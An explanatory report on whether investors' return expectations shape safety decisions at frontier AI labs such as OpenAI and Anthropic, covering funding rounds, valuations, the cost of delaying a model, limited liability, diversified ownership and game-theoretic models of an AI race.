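# Investor return expectations and safety decisions at AI labs

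## Who funds AI labs, and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some belong to large technology groups such as Google and Meta, which can pay for the work with profits from older businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no such parent and sell shares to raise money. By November 2026, investors valued each company at more than a trillion dollars. Investors who buy at that price profit only if revenue keeps growing fast. The people who run these companies decide how long to test a new model, whether to release it and how far to restrict it, and they say that a mistake could do grave harm. The dispute is about whether investors' expected returns affect the labs' safety decisions, and if so, in which direction.

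### Why the labs need outside capital

Most of the money goes on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on it in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Revenue over the same six months was $16.3 billion, so the company was close to covering its running costs. WGCU, in *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out certain costs, while the Los Angeles Times, in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, reported an operating loss of $693 million.

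The larger need comes from what Anthropic has promised to pay later, since a lab has to order chips and data-centre space well before it has the customers to use them. *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026) puts these commitments at about $895.4 billion, with some $70 billion due within twelve months. The Los Angeles Times put the deals that Anthropic cannot cancel at roughly $500 billion, "depending on how one counts". Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, so the next year's commitments alone would use all of it and leave nothing for salaries. Growth closes the gap, with Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) reaching $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month before.

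OpenAI is further from covering its costs. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. It took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI (2026) describes its plan as a loop in which more computing makes better models, better models bring in more users and revenue, and the revenue buys more computing. Someone has to finance the computing in each round before it brings in revenue.

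### Who supplies the money, and how they earn a return

In a funding round, a company raises money by selling new shares to investors at an agreed price. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital buy shares with money they manage for others, and profit when they sell them for more than they paid. Asset managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price do the same, as do sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth. Anthropic (2026) listed the sovereign funds GIC and Temasek of Singapore and MGX of Abu Dhabi among the backers of its $65 billion round of May 2026. All these investors gain little from a lab that stays solvent but doesn't grow in value.

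Technology companies are in a different position because many of them also sell to the labs. Amazon, which rents out computing, agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Google both hold shares in Anthropic, which has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion and Google $114.5 billion for computing. The chip makers AMD, Broadcom and TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its stock-market listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). An investor that is also a supplier can earn money from both its shares and its sales, so it has a reason to want the lab to use more computing even when the share price is flat.

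Lenders earn interest and fees. A group of banks that includes JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs has given OpenAI a credit line of about $4.7 billion, which the company had not drawn on when it closed the March round. These banks gain nothing if OpenAI's value doubles but could lose whatever they have lent if it collapses, so one would expect them to be more cautious than shareholders. Convertible notes are loans that turn into shares, so their holders, unlike ordinary lenders, gain when the company's share price rises. Anthropic's notes gained so much value that they account for most of a $94.3 billion accounting charge in its results for the first nine months of 2026.

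Public shareholders can first invest at an initial public offering (IPO), when a company sells shares to the public for the first time and they begin trading on an exchange. Before an IPO in the United States, the company must disclose the investment's risks in a prospectus, filed as Form S-1. In its prospectus, Anthropic told buyers to expect no dividends "in the foreseeable future", so their return, too, has to come from a rising share price. Many of these shareholders will buy without forming a view of the company, because they are funds that track a stock index. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that such funds will buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering by the end of 2026.

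The remaining group is employees, who take part of their pay in shares. Before a listing, they can turn those shares into cash only through a secondary sale, in which employees or earlier investors sell existing shares and the company receives no new money. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale in which holders may sell a set amount at a set price. Start-ups use such sales to keep staff without having to list (Fortune, 2025). In the OpenAI sale that Fortune described, people with at least two years at the company could take part, but OpenAI's investors could not. Press reports do not always distinguish secondary sales from funding rounds. Reuters' headline *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* (2023) refers to a funding round, whereas Clark's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* describes a sale of employee shares at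 about the same date and price.

### Valuations since 2023

A valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares. Valuations are easy to misread because there are several ways to calculate them. A post-money valuation includes the cash a company has just raised, while a pre-money valuation leaves it out, so OpenAI's $852 billion post-money valuation in March 2026 corresponds to $730 billion pre-money. A basic share count includes only existing shares, and a fully diluted count adds stock options and similar rights to future shares. At its IPO price of $83, Anthropic was valued at about $1.1 trillion on a basic count and about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted one.

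The figures also differ in how firm they are. Both companies announced most of their large rounds themselves, OpenAI for instance in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) and *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), and Anthropic in a release for its September 2025 round (Anthropic (2025) gives the price as post-money). For the rest one depends on reporters and their sources:

- For OpenAI's tender offer of February 2024, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) has a precise price where Reuters' *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* (2024) has "$80 billion or more".
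- Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, covered the employee sale of October 2025.
- For Anthropic in 2023, Clark, in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, is close to the $4 billion in Connect Money's *Google-Backed AI Startup Anthropic Raises $450M in Series C Funding*. The February 2026 price comes from Quartz (2026).
- OpenAI's autumn 2026 round appears at $1.25 trillion both in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* and in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Only The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) specifies that this is pre-money.

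| Date | Company | Deal | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | OpenAI | Secondary sale, over $300 million | $27–29 billion | Reuters; Clark |
| 2023 | Anthropic | Funding round, $450 million | About $4 billion | Clark; Connect Money |
| February 2024 | OpenAI | Tender offer | $86 billion | Bloomberg |
| 2 October 2024 | OpenAI | Funding round, $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money | OpenAI |
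| 31 March 2025 | OpenAI | Funding round, $40 billion | $300 billion post-money | OpenAI |
| 2 September 2025 | Anthropic | Funding round, $13 billion | $183 billion post-money | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Secondary sale by employees | $500 billion | Ghaffary |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Funding round | $380 billion | Quartz |
| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI | Funding round, $122 billion | $852 billion post-money | OpenAI |
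| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Funding round, $65 billion | $965 billion post-money | Anthropic |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | First $11 billion of a round | $1.25 trillion, reportedly pre-money | CNA; The Paypers |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | IPO, $81.3 billion | $1.1 trillion basic, $1.5 trillion fully diluted | Khaleej Times |

OpenAI's valuation rose about thirtyfold in the three years to March 2026, and Anthropic's rose more than two hundredfold between 2023 and May 2026. Investors therefore have very different amounts at stake in the next year's growth, depending on when they bought. If Anthropic lost nine-tenths of its value, a fund that bought at $965 billion would lose most of its investment, while one that bought at $4 billion would still be well ahead.

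### What counts as a safety decision

In this report, a safety decision is a choice by a lab that changes how much risk a model poses or how well the lab understands that risk. Such decisions include how long to test a model, whether to release or delay it, what safeguards to adopt, and how to allocate staff. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic held back the full internal deployment of an advanced model to test it further. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects.

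The last kind of safety decision concerns written policy, above all the safety framework, which is a lab's published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before training continues or the model is released. Changing these rules is a safety decision whether the change is a broken promise or an update, and it can be hard to tell which it is. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having published the full definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old scheme, and that its current policy specifies which capabilities would trigger the fourth level.

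Outsiders can see some of these decisions much better than others. Releases are public, and policies mostly are too. But outsiders usually learn how many weeks testers had, or how many engineers moved from safety work to product work, only if the lab discloses it, and labs are more willing to disclose that they added testers than that they removed some.

### Three rival claims

One claim is that investors push labs to take more risk. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that a listing will bring "new pressure to deliver profits", and Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* likewise describes a tension between safety and obligations to shareholders. The economic argument for the claim rests on limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but they do not pay for harm beyond the company's assets,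 so a gamble with a large potential profit can appeal to them even if it could do great harm to outsiders. Evidence for the claim would be an investor asking for an earlier release, funding paid only when a lab reaches a milestone, or a lab that reversed a decision to delay a release after its share price fell.

If a lab loosened a policy shortly before a financing, the timing would be weaker evidence of investor influence than it seems. Anthropic set a new price for its shares in September 2025 and in February, May and November 2026, so any policy change it made between the first and last of those dates fell within about three months of one of them.

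The opposing claim is that investors have no influence on safety decisions because founders make those decisions. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, can elect most of the board. The Los Angeles Times columnist says ordinary shareholders could do "nothing" about bad management. Both labs are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

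The claim that investors are indifferent to safety decisions combines two separate claims, that they do not care about those decisions and that they cannot affect them. An investor might care a great deal and have no vote. Investors can also have influence without a vote, because a company that needs more money next year has to please whoever might supply it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI set out to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more and had to settle for less money at a lower valuation, and no shareholder needed a vote to bring that about. The indifference claim would gain support if labs made decisions that cost investors a lot and still raised money on the same terms, or if share prices did not move on safety news. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on the day of the listing that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", but such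 a pledge is weak evidence until keeping it is expensive.

Others hold that investors favour safety, because accidents and lost trust destroy value. Anthropic's accounts make this plausible. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time, so a frightening incident could reduce revenue within weeks. Some analysts also rate a lab's governance. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" in a pre-IPO scorecard. But the score depended on matters such as who controls the votes and whether the Trust keeps its status, which are only loosely related to how well anyone tests the models.

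Investors would give better evidence that they value safety by asking for safeguards that reduce revenue, or by paying more for the safer of two labs with similar growth. A fall in share price after an accident would show only that investors dislike accidents. They might still refuse to pay to prevent them, and they have less reason to care about harms that don't affect the company.

### Competition and the founders' own ambition

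Two other forces can produce the same behaviour that people blame on investors. One is competition. Amodei describes the leading American labs as often only a few months apart, so even a lab with no outside shareholders would worry about a six-week delay. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in the ABC News report whether labs would rethink their guardrails as they face more competitors, including openly available Chinese models. Her concern is about rivals and customers, so it would apply whoever owned the labs.

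The other is the founders' wish to grow. OpenAI argues that the fastest way to spread the benefits of AI is to give people access to it early, and Amodei opposes a halt to development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first. People who believe these things will press ahead without pressure from outside investors. They also have money at stake. Anthropic's founders are large investors themselves, together owning about 10% of the company, a holding worth nearly $150 billion at the IPO price.

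Investor pressure is the part of a decision that would change if the lab had the same rivals and founders but funders who would accept a lower return. Nobody can run that experiment, so the nearest substitute is to look at timing and detail. A lab that hurries because of competition should do so when a rival releases a model, while one that hurries for its investors should do so when it needs money or when a contract sets a date. The two causes are still hard to separate, because labs compete for capital as well as for customers. OpenAI was moving quickly in October 2026 to secure investors' commitments ahead of Anthropic's listing, according to sources cited in The Paypers.

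Investors can also affect safety through their choice of whom to fund, without pressing anyone. If they prefer founders who already want to move fast, more money will go to fast-moving labs and less to cautious ones, with no letter or phone call as evidence of the investors' influence.

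## What a valuation requires, and what a delay costs investors

An investor's required return is the yearly gain that makes an investment's risk worth taking. Together with the purchase price, it determines how much the company has to be worth when the investor sells. It also determines how much each week of delay costs, since the investor could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much caution an investor who cared only about money would want, but not to determine what any investor has asked a lab to do. The amount of caution depends a good deal on what else the investor owns.

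### How fast a lab has to grow

The basic formula is:

future value = price paid × (1 + required return)^years ÷ (1 − dilution)

The price is the valuation of the whole company at purchase. Dilution is the fraction by which a holder's percentage shrinks as the company issues new shares. An investor who bought into OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and wants 25% a year for five years needs the company to be worth about $2.6 trillion in 2031, since 1.25⁵ is about 3.05. With 15% dilution, the company has to be worth $3.06 trillion.

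The 25% is an assumption about the return a buyer might want from a risky private company. The 15% is also an assumption, and probably low, since the $122 billion round in March alone came to about 14% of the company.

Converting value to revenue requires one more assumption, the price-to-revenue multiple, which is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* put OpenAI's revenue at around $2 billion a month, an annual run rate of $24 billion, so the March buyers paid about 35 times revenue. Multiples usually fall as a company matures, because part of the price is for future growth. If buyers in 2031 pay 20 times revenue, OpenAI needs $153 billion a year to be worth $3.06 trillion. If they pay ten times, it needs $306 billion. Starting from $24 billion, revenue would have to grow 45% a year for five years to reach the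 lower figure, or 66% a year to reach the higher one.

Most of the growth OpenAI needs follows from the price of its shares rather than the return investors want. Suppose a more patient funder had invested at the same $852 billion valuation and would accept 15% a year instead of 25%. At ten times revenue and with the same dilution, OpenAI would still need about $202 billion of revenue in 2031, or growth of 53% a year. A funder who wanted to free the company from that requirement would have to pay less for the shares, and the company would then raise less money or sell a larger stake.

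OpenAI was ahead of this schedule by the autumn. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, an annual pace of $40 billion and two-thirds more than in March. But by November its valuation had risen to $1.25 trillion. A buyer at that price who wants the same 25% annual return needs the company to be worth about $3.8 trillion after five years, or $4.5 trillion with dilution. If growth slowed for a year, the March buyer could still be on track for that return, but the November buyer could not, because the November price already included the earlier growth.

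These calculations treat the outcome as certain. If a buyer sees a 25% chance that the shares end up worthless, OpenAI has to be worth about $4.1 trillion otherwise for the buyer to earn the required return on average. A buyer who sees a risk of total loss therefore needs faster growth if the company survives, which is a problem if fast growth contributes to that risk.

### The price of six weeks

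Suppose a lab delays everything by six weeks, so that each dollar it will ever earn or spend comes six weeks later. At a required return of 15%, a dollar that comes six weeks late is worth 1 ÷ 1.15^(6/52), or about 98.4 cents. The company's equity, meaning the value of all its shares, therefore falls by about 1.6%. (The 15% is again an assumption, lower than 25% because holders of a listed share can sell it on any trading day. At 25% the loss would be 2.5%.)

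Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the IPO price of $83. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which values the company at about $1.42 trillion. 1.6% of that is roughly $23 billion. That is a lot of money for a six-week delay, but it looks smaller as an annual return. An investor who bought OpenAI shares in March earns 24.4% a year instead of 25% if the company reaches $2.6 trillion six weeks late.

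The estimate may well be too high, because a lab rarely delays everything. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that Anthropic's six-week delay affected an unreleased generation and left the current models on sale. If a third of the company's value depends on the next generation, the loss is about 0.5%, or $7.6 billion. The loss may be smaller still if engineers spend the delay on security work they would otherwise have had to do later, because the release might then slip by less than six weeks.

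The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that costs are delayed along with revenue. A lab has to pay for the computing it has ordered whether or not it trains anything. Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months are about $70 billion, or about $8 billion for every six weeks. Much of that computing serves existing customers, so only the idle part counts as a loss.

A bigger worry is losing the lead, because the American labs are close together and, by Amodei's account in the WPXI report, rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A customer who moves to a rival during the weeks of delay may stay there. If the delay permanently handed 5% of Anthropic's future profits to competitors, the total loss would be about 6.5%, or $93 billion, four times the cost of the lost time alone.

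*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly uses a formal model to split the hurdle to slowing down into discounting (money comes later), a contest part (a rival may get there first) and the harm that one lab's risk does to others. The 1.6% covers only discounting. If every lab waited six weeks together, the contest part would largely disappear, so an investor could sensibly favour a common slowdown but object to one lab slowing down alone.

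### When waiting pays

A delay is worth its cost to shareholders if it lowers the chance of a disaster enough. Let p be the chance that shareholders lose everything if the lab goes ahead now, and q the chance if it waits. Going ahead is worth (1 − p) times the company's value, and waiting is worth (1 − q) times that value, reduced by 1.6%. When both chances are small, waiting is better if p − q is more than about 1.6 percentage points. (The exact threshold is 1.6 × (1 − q) points, which falls as q rises.) Shareholders would therefore gain from a delay that cuts the chance of losing everything from 5% to 3%, but lose from one that cuts it only to 4%.

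If the same disaster would also cost people outside the company ten times what the company is worth, the total loss is eleven times its value, and the threshold falls to 1.6 ÷ 11, or about 0.15 points. Any delay that reduces the risk by between 0.15 and 1.6 points then has a net benefit overall but costs shareholders money. At a valuation of $1.42 trillion, for instance, a delay that reduces the risk by half a point costs shareholders $23 billion and saves them about $7 billion in expected losses, but it saves outsiders about $71 billion.

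This leaves out what users lose by waiting. If users lost as much from a six-week delay as shareholders do, the combined threshold would double to about 0.3 points. The threshold could be higher still for a model that speeds up medical research.

The rule's weakness is that nobody knows how many percentage points of risk six weeks of extra testing would remove. An investor who puts the total risk at 1% will never find such a delay profitable, because it would have to remove 1.6 points. One who puts the total risk at 20% might easily find it profitable. These two investors could want the same return and hold the same number of shares, yet disagree about whether the lab should delay.

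Most accidents would not wipe out the company either. If an accident would destroy a third of the company's value, a delay has to cut the chance of that accident by nearly five percentage points to be worth its cost to investors. For a lab short of cash, waiting can raise the chance of ruin, because the money may run out before the new model earns any. OpenAI is more exposed to this risk than Anthropic because its losses are larger.

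### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

The gap between 1.6 and 0.15 points comes from limited liability, since victims can collect no more than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people behave when they are "judgment proof", the legal term for being unable to pay a full judgment. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability like one that causes $30,000, since $30,000 is all they can lose. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

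In the model, an injurer chooses how much care x to take, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises. If an accident does harm L, the level of care that is best overall minimises x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral injurer (one who cares only about the average outcome) minimises x + p(x)y instead if its assets y are smaller than L. It therefore takes less care than is best, and takes none if its assets are small enough.

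That result holds under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less than due care. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under this rule because due care removes the liability, so it is worth taking even for injurers who could not pay in full. This helps with AI labs only if a court can decide how much testing counts as due care, which is harder for a new kind of model than for a familiar machine.

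A company worth more than a trillion dollars can still be judgment proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, because most of its value is expected future profit. A disaster that ended the business would destroy that profit, so victims could not collect it. The high valuation does give the owners more to lose, which ought to make them more careful.

A rising valuation should make shareholders more willing to pay for safety work with a fixed price, such as testing or safety staff. When Anthropic was worth $4 billion, a $100 million testing programme would have had to cut the chance of ruin by 2.5 percentage points to pay for itself. At $1.42 trillion, it would have to cut that chance by only about 0.007 points, or one in 14,000. A rising valuation should not make shareholders more willing to accept delays, because the cost of waiting grows in proportion to the value at risk.

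Shavell also considered possible remedies, including laws that make risky companies buy liability insurance. Without such a law, risk-neutral injurers with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause buy no insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that these laws tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they cannot. Courts can also extend liability to parties connected with the injurer, which for a lab could mean its large investors. That reduces risk only if those parties have some control over the company, and shareholders in the labs have little.

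### Owners with other things to lose

The discussion so far has assumed that the shareholder owns shares in only one company. Most large investors own shares across the market, and Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, argues that this changes what they should want. A diversified owner gains from curbing the harm one company does whenever the owner's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit to the other holdings.

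Condon's example is climate change. Suppose BlackRock, a large asset manager, forced Chevron and Exxon to cut emissions by 40%, and their shares fell by 20%. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies. Condon uses a standard model of the climate and the economy to estimate that BlackRock would avoid $9.7 billion of damage to the rest of its portfolio, which would more than cover the loss. She calls this an oversimplification. The benefits also build up over a century, so a higher discount rate would shrink them. An AI accident could come much sooner, which makes the argument somewhat stronger for labs than for oil companies.

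The argument fits an index fund best. Suppose a lab makes up 2% of the fund. A six-week delay costs the fund 1.6% of that holding, or 0.032% of the fund's value. An accident that wiped out the lab and cut the value of everything else in the fund by 10% would cost it 11.8%. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the fund if it lowers the chance of such an accident by at least about 0.27 percentage points. That is much closer to the threshold for society as a whole than to the 1.6 points for an owner who holds only the lab. If the fund also owns the lab's listed rivals, it has little reason to mind the lab losing its lead, since customers who leave one of the fund's companies mostly end up at another.

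But the same fund also owns chip makers, cloud companies and many other businesses that hope to profit from better models. If the delay also costs the rest of the portfolio just 0.02% of its value, the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.44 points. The calculation leaves out harm to people that doesn't affect any listed company. Gosling's *Universal owners and climate change* sets two conditions for this kind of reasoning to justify investor action, and finds that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C has difficulty meeting either. One problem is that nobody can be sure the goal is financially best for the whole portfolio. The same doubt applies to slowing down AI, because the portfolio could gain from the technology as well as be harmed by it.

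A venture fund has few such cross-holdings. Its clients may own many other assets, but its managers earn a share of this fund's profits, so their threshold is the full 1.6 points, or 2.5 if they want 25% a year. They may care even less about a risk if they plan to sell soon. If the risk stays hidden until it causes harm, a fund that sells beforehand keeps the gains from an early release and passes the risk to the buyer.

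Founders have the most concentrated holdings. A 1.6% loss on the Anthropic founders' combined stake of nearly $150 billion is about $2.4 billion. But someone with almost all their wealth in one company has good reason to fear losing it. Suppose a founder has one dollar outside the company for every hundred inside, and minds each halving of wealth equally, whether from $20 billion to $10 billion or from $2 billion to $1 billion. A delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of losing the whole stake by at least about 0.35 percentage points. So on financial grounds alone, a founder can be more cautious than a venture fund, contrary to the usual picture of entrepreneurs as gamblers.

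Shareholders may also favor a delay out of conscience. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that shareholders are people who care about things besides money. They assume that the company's damage does not hit its shareholders, so their argument doesn't rest on diversification. In their model, a company can be clean or dirty, and the dirty option earns more but harms others. A shareholder votes for clean if the weight they put on harm to others is greater than the lost profit divided by the harm avoided. In the half-point delay above, shareholders lose a net $16 billion and outsiders are spared $71 billion, so a shareholder would vote to wait if they would give up more than about 22 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm.

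Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for a choice only when they help make it. On this assumption, someone who would vote for a company to take the clean option will willingly hold shares in a dirty company, and pay full price for them, if someone else made the decision. If they are right, a lab's share price could show no penalty for recklessness even if most of its shareholders disapproved.

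They also describe an "amoral drift". A bidder who cares only about profit offers shareholders slightly more than the company is worth if it stays clean. Each small shareholder sells, reasoning that one sale won't decide the outcome, and the bidder then turns the company dirty. They note that American law has since made such bids harder. A founder who keeps control of the votes can also block them. Shareholders sometimes push the other way. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes investors who press companies into actions that may reduce market value.

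A founder who cares about outsiders still has to think about rivals. Hart and Zingales consider a company whose only competitor has chosen to be dirty. If the company stays clean, it may lose the market to the competitor, which may then do more damage than the company would have done. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that situation. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

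A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more ability decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners on safety. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium).

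Suppose n teams all choose safety level s, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as ability matters more.

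Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

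The percentages are useful for comparing cases in the table, but they depend on the scale chosen for μ and are not forecasts. Knowledge increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. More teams usually increase the danger too, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the danger is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

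This model does not include investors, but their funding could change its inputs. If the next round of funding goes to whichever lab leads, losing to a rival is worse for a lab, which the model represents as a higher e. For two teams that know each other's capability, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%. Investors who fund a new lab also raise n. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by AI firms to share out extreme profits. Such a promise should make winning less lucrative, so it would probably counter the effect of funding that rewards the leader.

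Capital can also make the race safer. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If investors put most of their money behind the leader, its lead grows and it can be more cautious. But a lab has to take the lead before it gets the money, so the temptation to cut corners on safety moves to the stage when the labs are still close together.

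Investors who own shares in several labs have less reason to care which one wins, so e is low for them. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and MGX, one of Anthropic's backers in May 2026, also took part in OpenAI's March round, according to Verdict. Their low e makes the race safer only if they have a say in how the labs run it.

Other models put more weight on the harm from a disaster, with mixed results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a lab deploys. Every player suffers equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a lab compares waiting with deploying. The break-even rule, by contrast, assumes that a lab reduces the danger by waiting. If a rival will release an equally risky model next month, that reduction may be close to zero. But the paper's result also depends on the winner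 of the race taking everything, and investors evidently expect at least two labs to succeed, since they value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars each.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is less bleak and bears more directly on investors. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would end the profits of both. When the firms are level, both pause if their models are not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, and otherwise both race. A greater danger favours pausing, and so does a lower discount rate, the rate at which a firm marks down future profits. For a lab that decides as its investors would, that rate is the return they require. Owners who want 25% a year should therefore push a lab closer to racing than owners who want 15%, even with the same rivals and technology. Rivalry alone is still enough to make firms take excessive risks, as in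 *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rivals'.

All of this assumes that people make these decisions by calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people played a short, simplified race, their choices between safe and unsafe development depended on their position and on what their opponent did. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The experiment is weak evidence about labs, because the researchers had not specified these analyses in advance and an unsafe choice put only the player's own outcome at risk. If people who run labs react the same way, though, losing funding for coming second would put the most pressure on the labs already most tempted to cut corners.

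## Funding terms and what shareholders can enforce

Shareholders who stand to lose $23 billion from a six-week delay can prevent it only if they can withhold or reclaim money, outvote the people in charge, or win in court. Many funding terms affect what investors want a lab to do without giving them any of these powers, so the lab remains free to do something else.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it set up a company to take outside money, and announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. It expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors also had to accept that the company's duty to its charter, a statement of principles for developing AI safely, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

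A cap on returns changes how much risk an investor should want a company to take. Suppose someone put $10 million into OpenAI at a valuation of $2 billion, and later share issues cut their stake from 0.5% to 0.25%. If their return was capped at 100 times the investment, they could earn at most $1 billion, which they would reach once OpenAI was worth $400 billion. Beyond that point, their position would be much like a lender's, because a gamble that might double OpenAI's value would gain them nothing, while a disaster could still lose them the full billion.

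The cap had this effect only on investors whose returns were close to it. Someone who invested at a $157 billion valuation in October 2024 with the same 100-fold limit would not have reached it until OpenAI was worth $15.7 trillion. A lower multiple would have mattered sooner, but OpenAI did not publish a full list of later multiples.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in May 2025 that the company would replace the capped stakes with ordinary shares. He argued that the caps had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate advanced AI, but not with many strong competitors. The change took effect on 28 October 2025, the month in which employees sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI therefore dropped the caps at about the point where they would have started to limit the returns of the early investor in the example. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI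 Foundation, gave up its claim to the profits above the caps. In return, it received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

### Money that depended on a new corporate form

After its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI had strong financial reasons to restructure. It had raised $6.6 billion through convertible notes, and Reuters and other outlets reported that the new investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 alone, so it would probably have had to find other investors before it could repay them in 2026.

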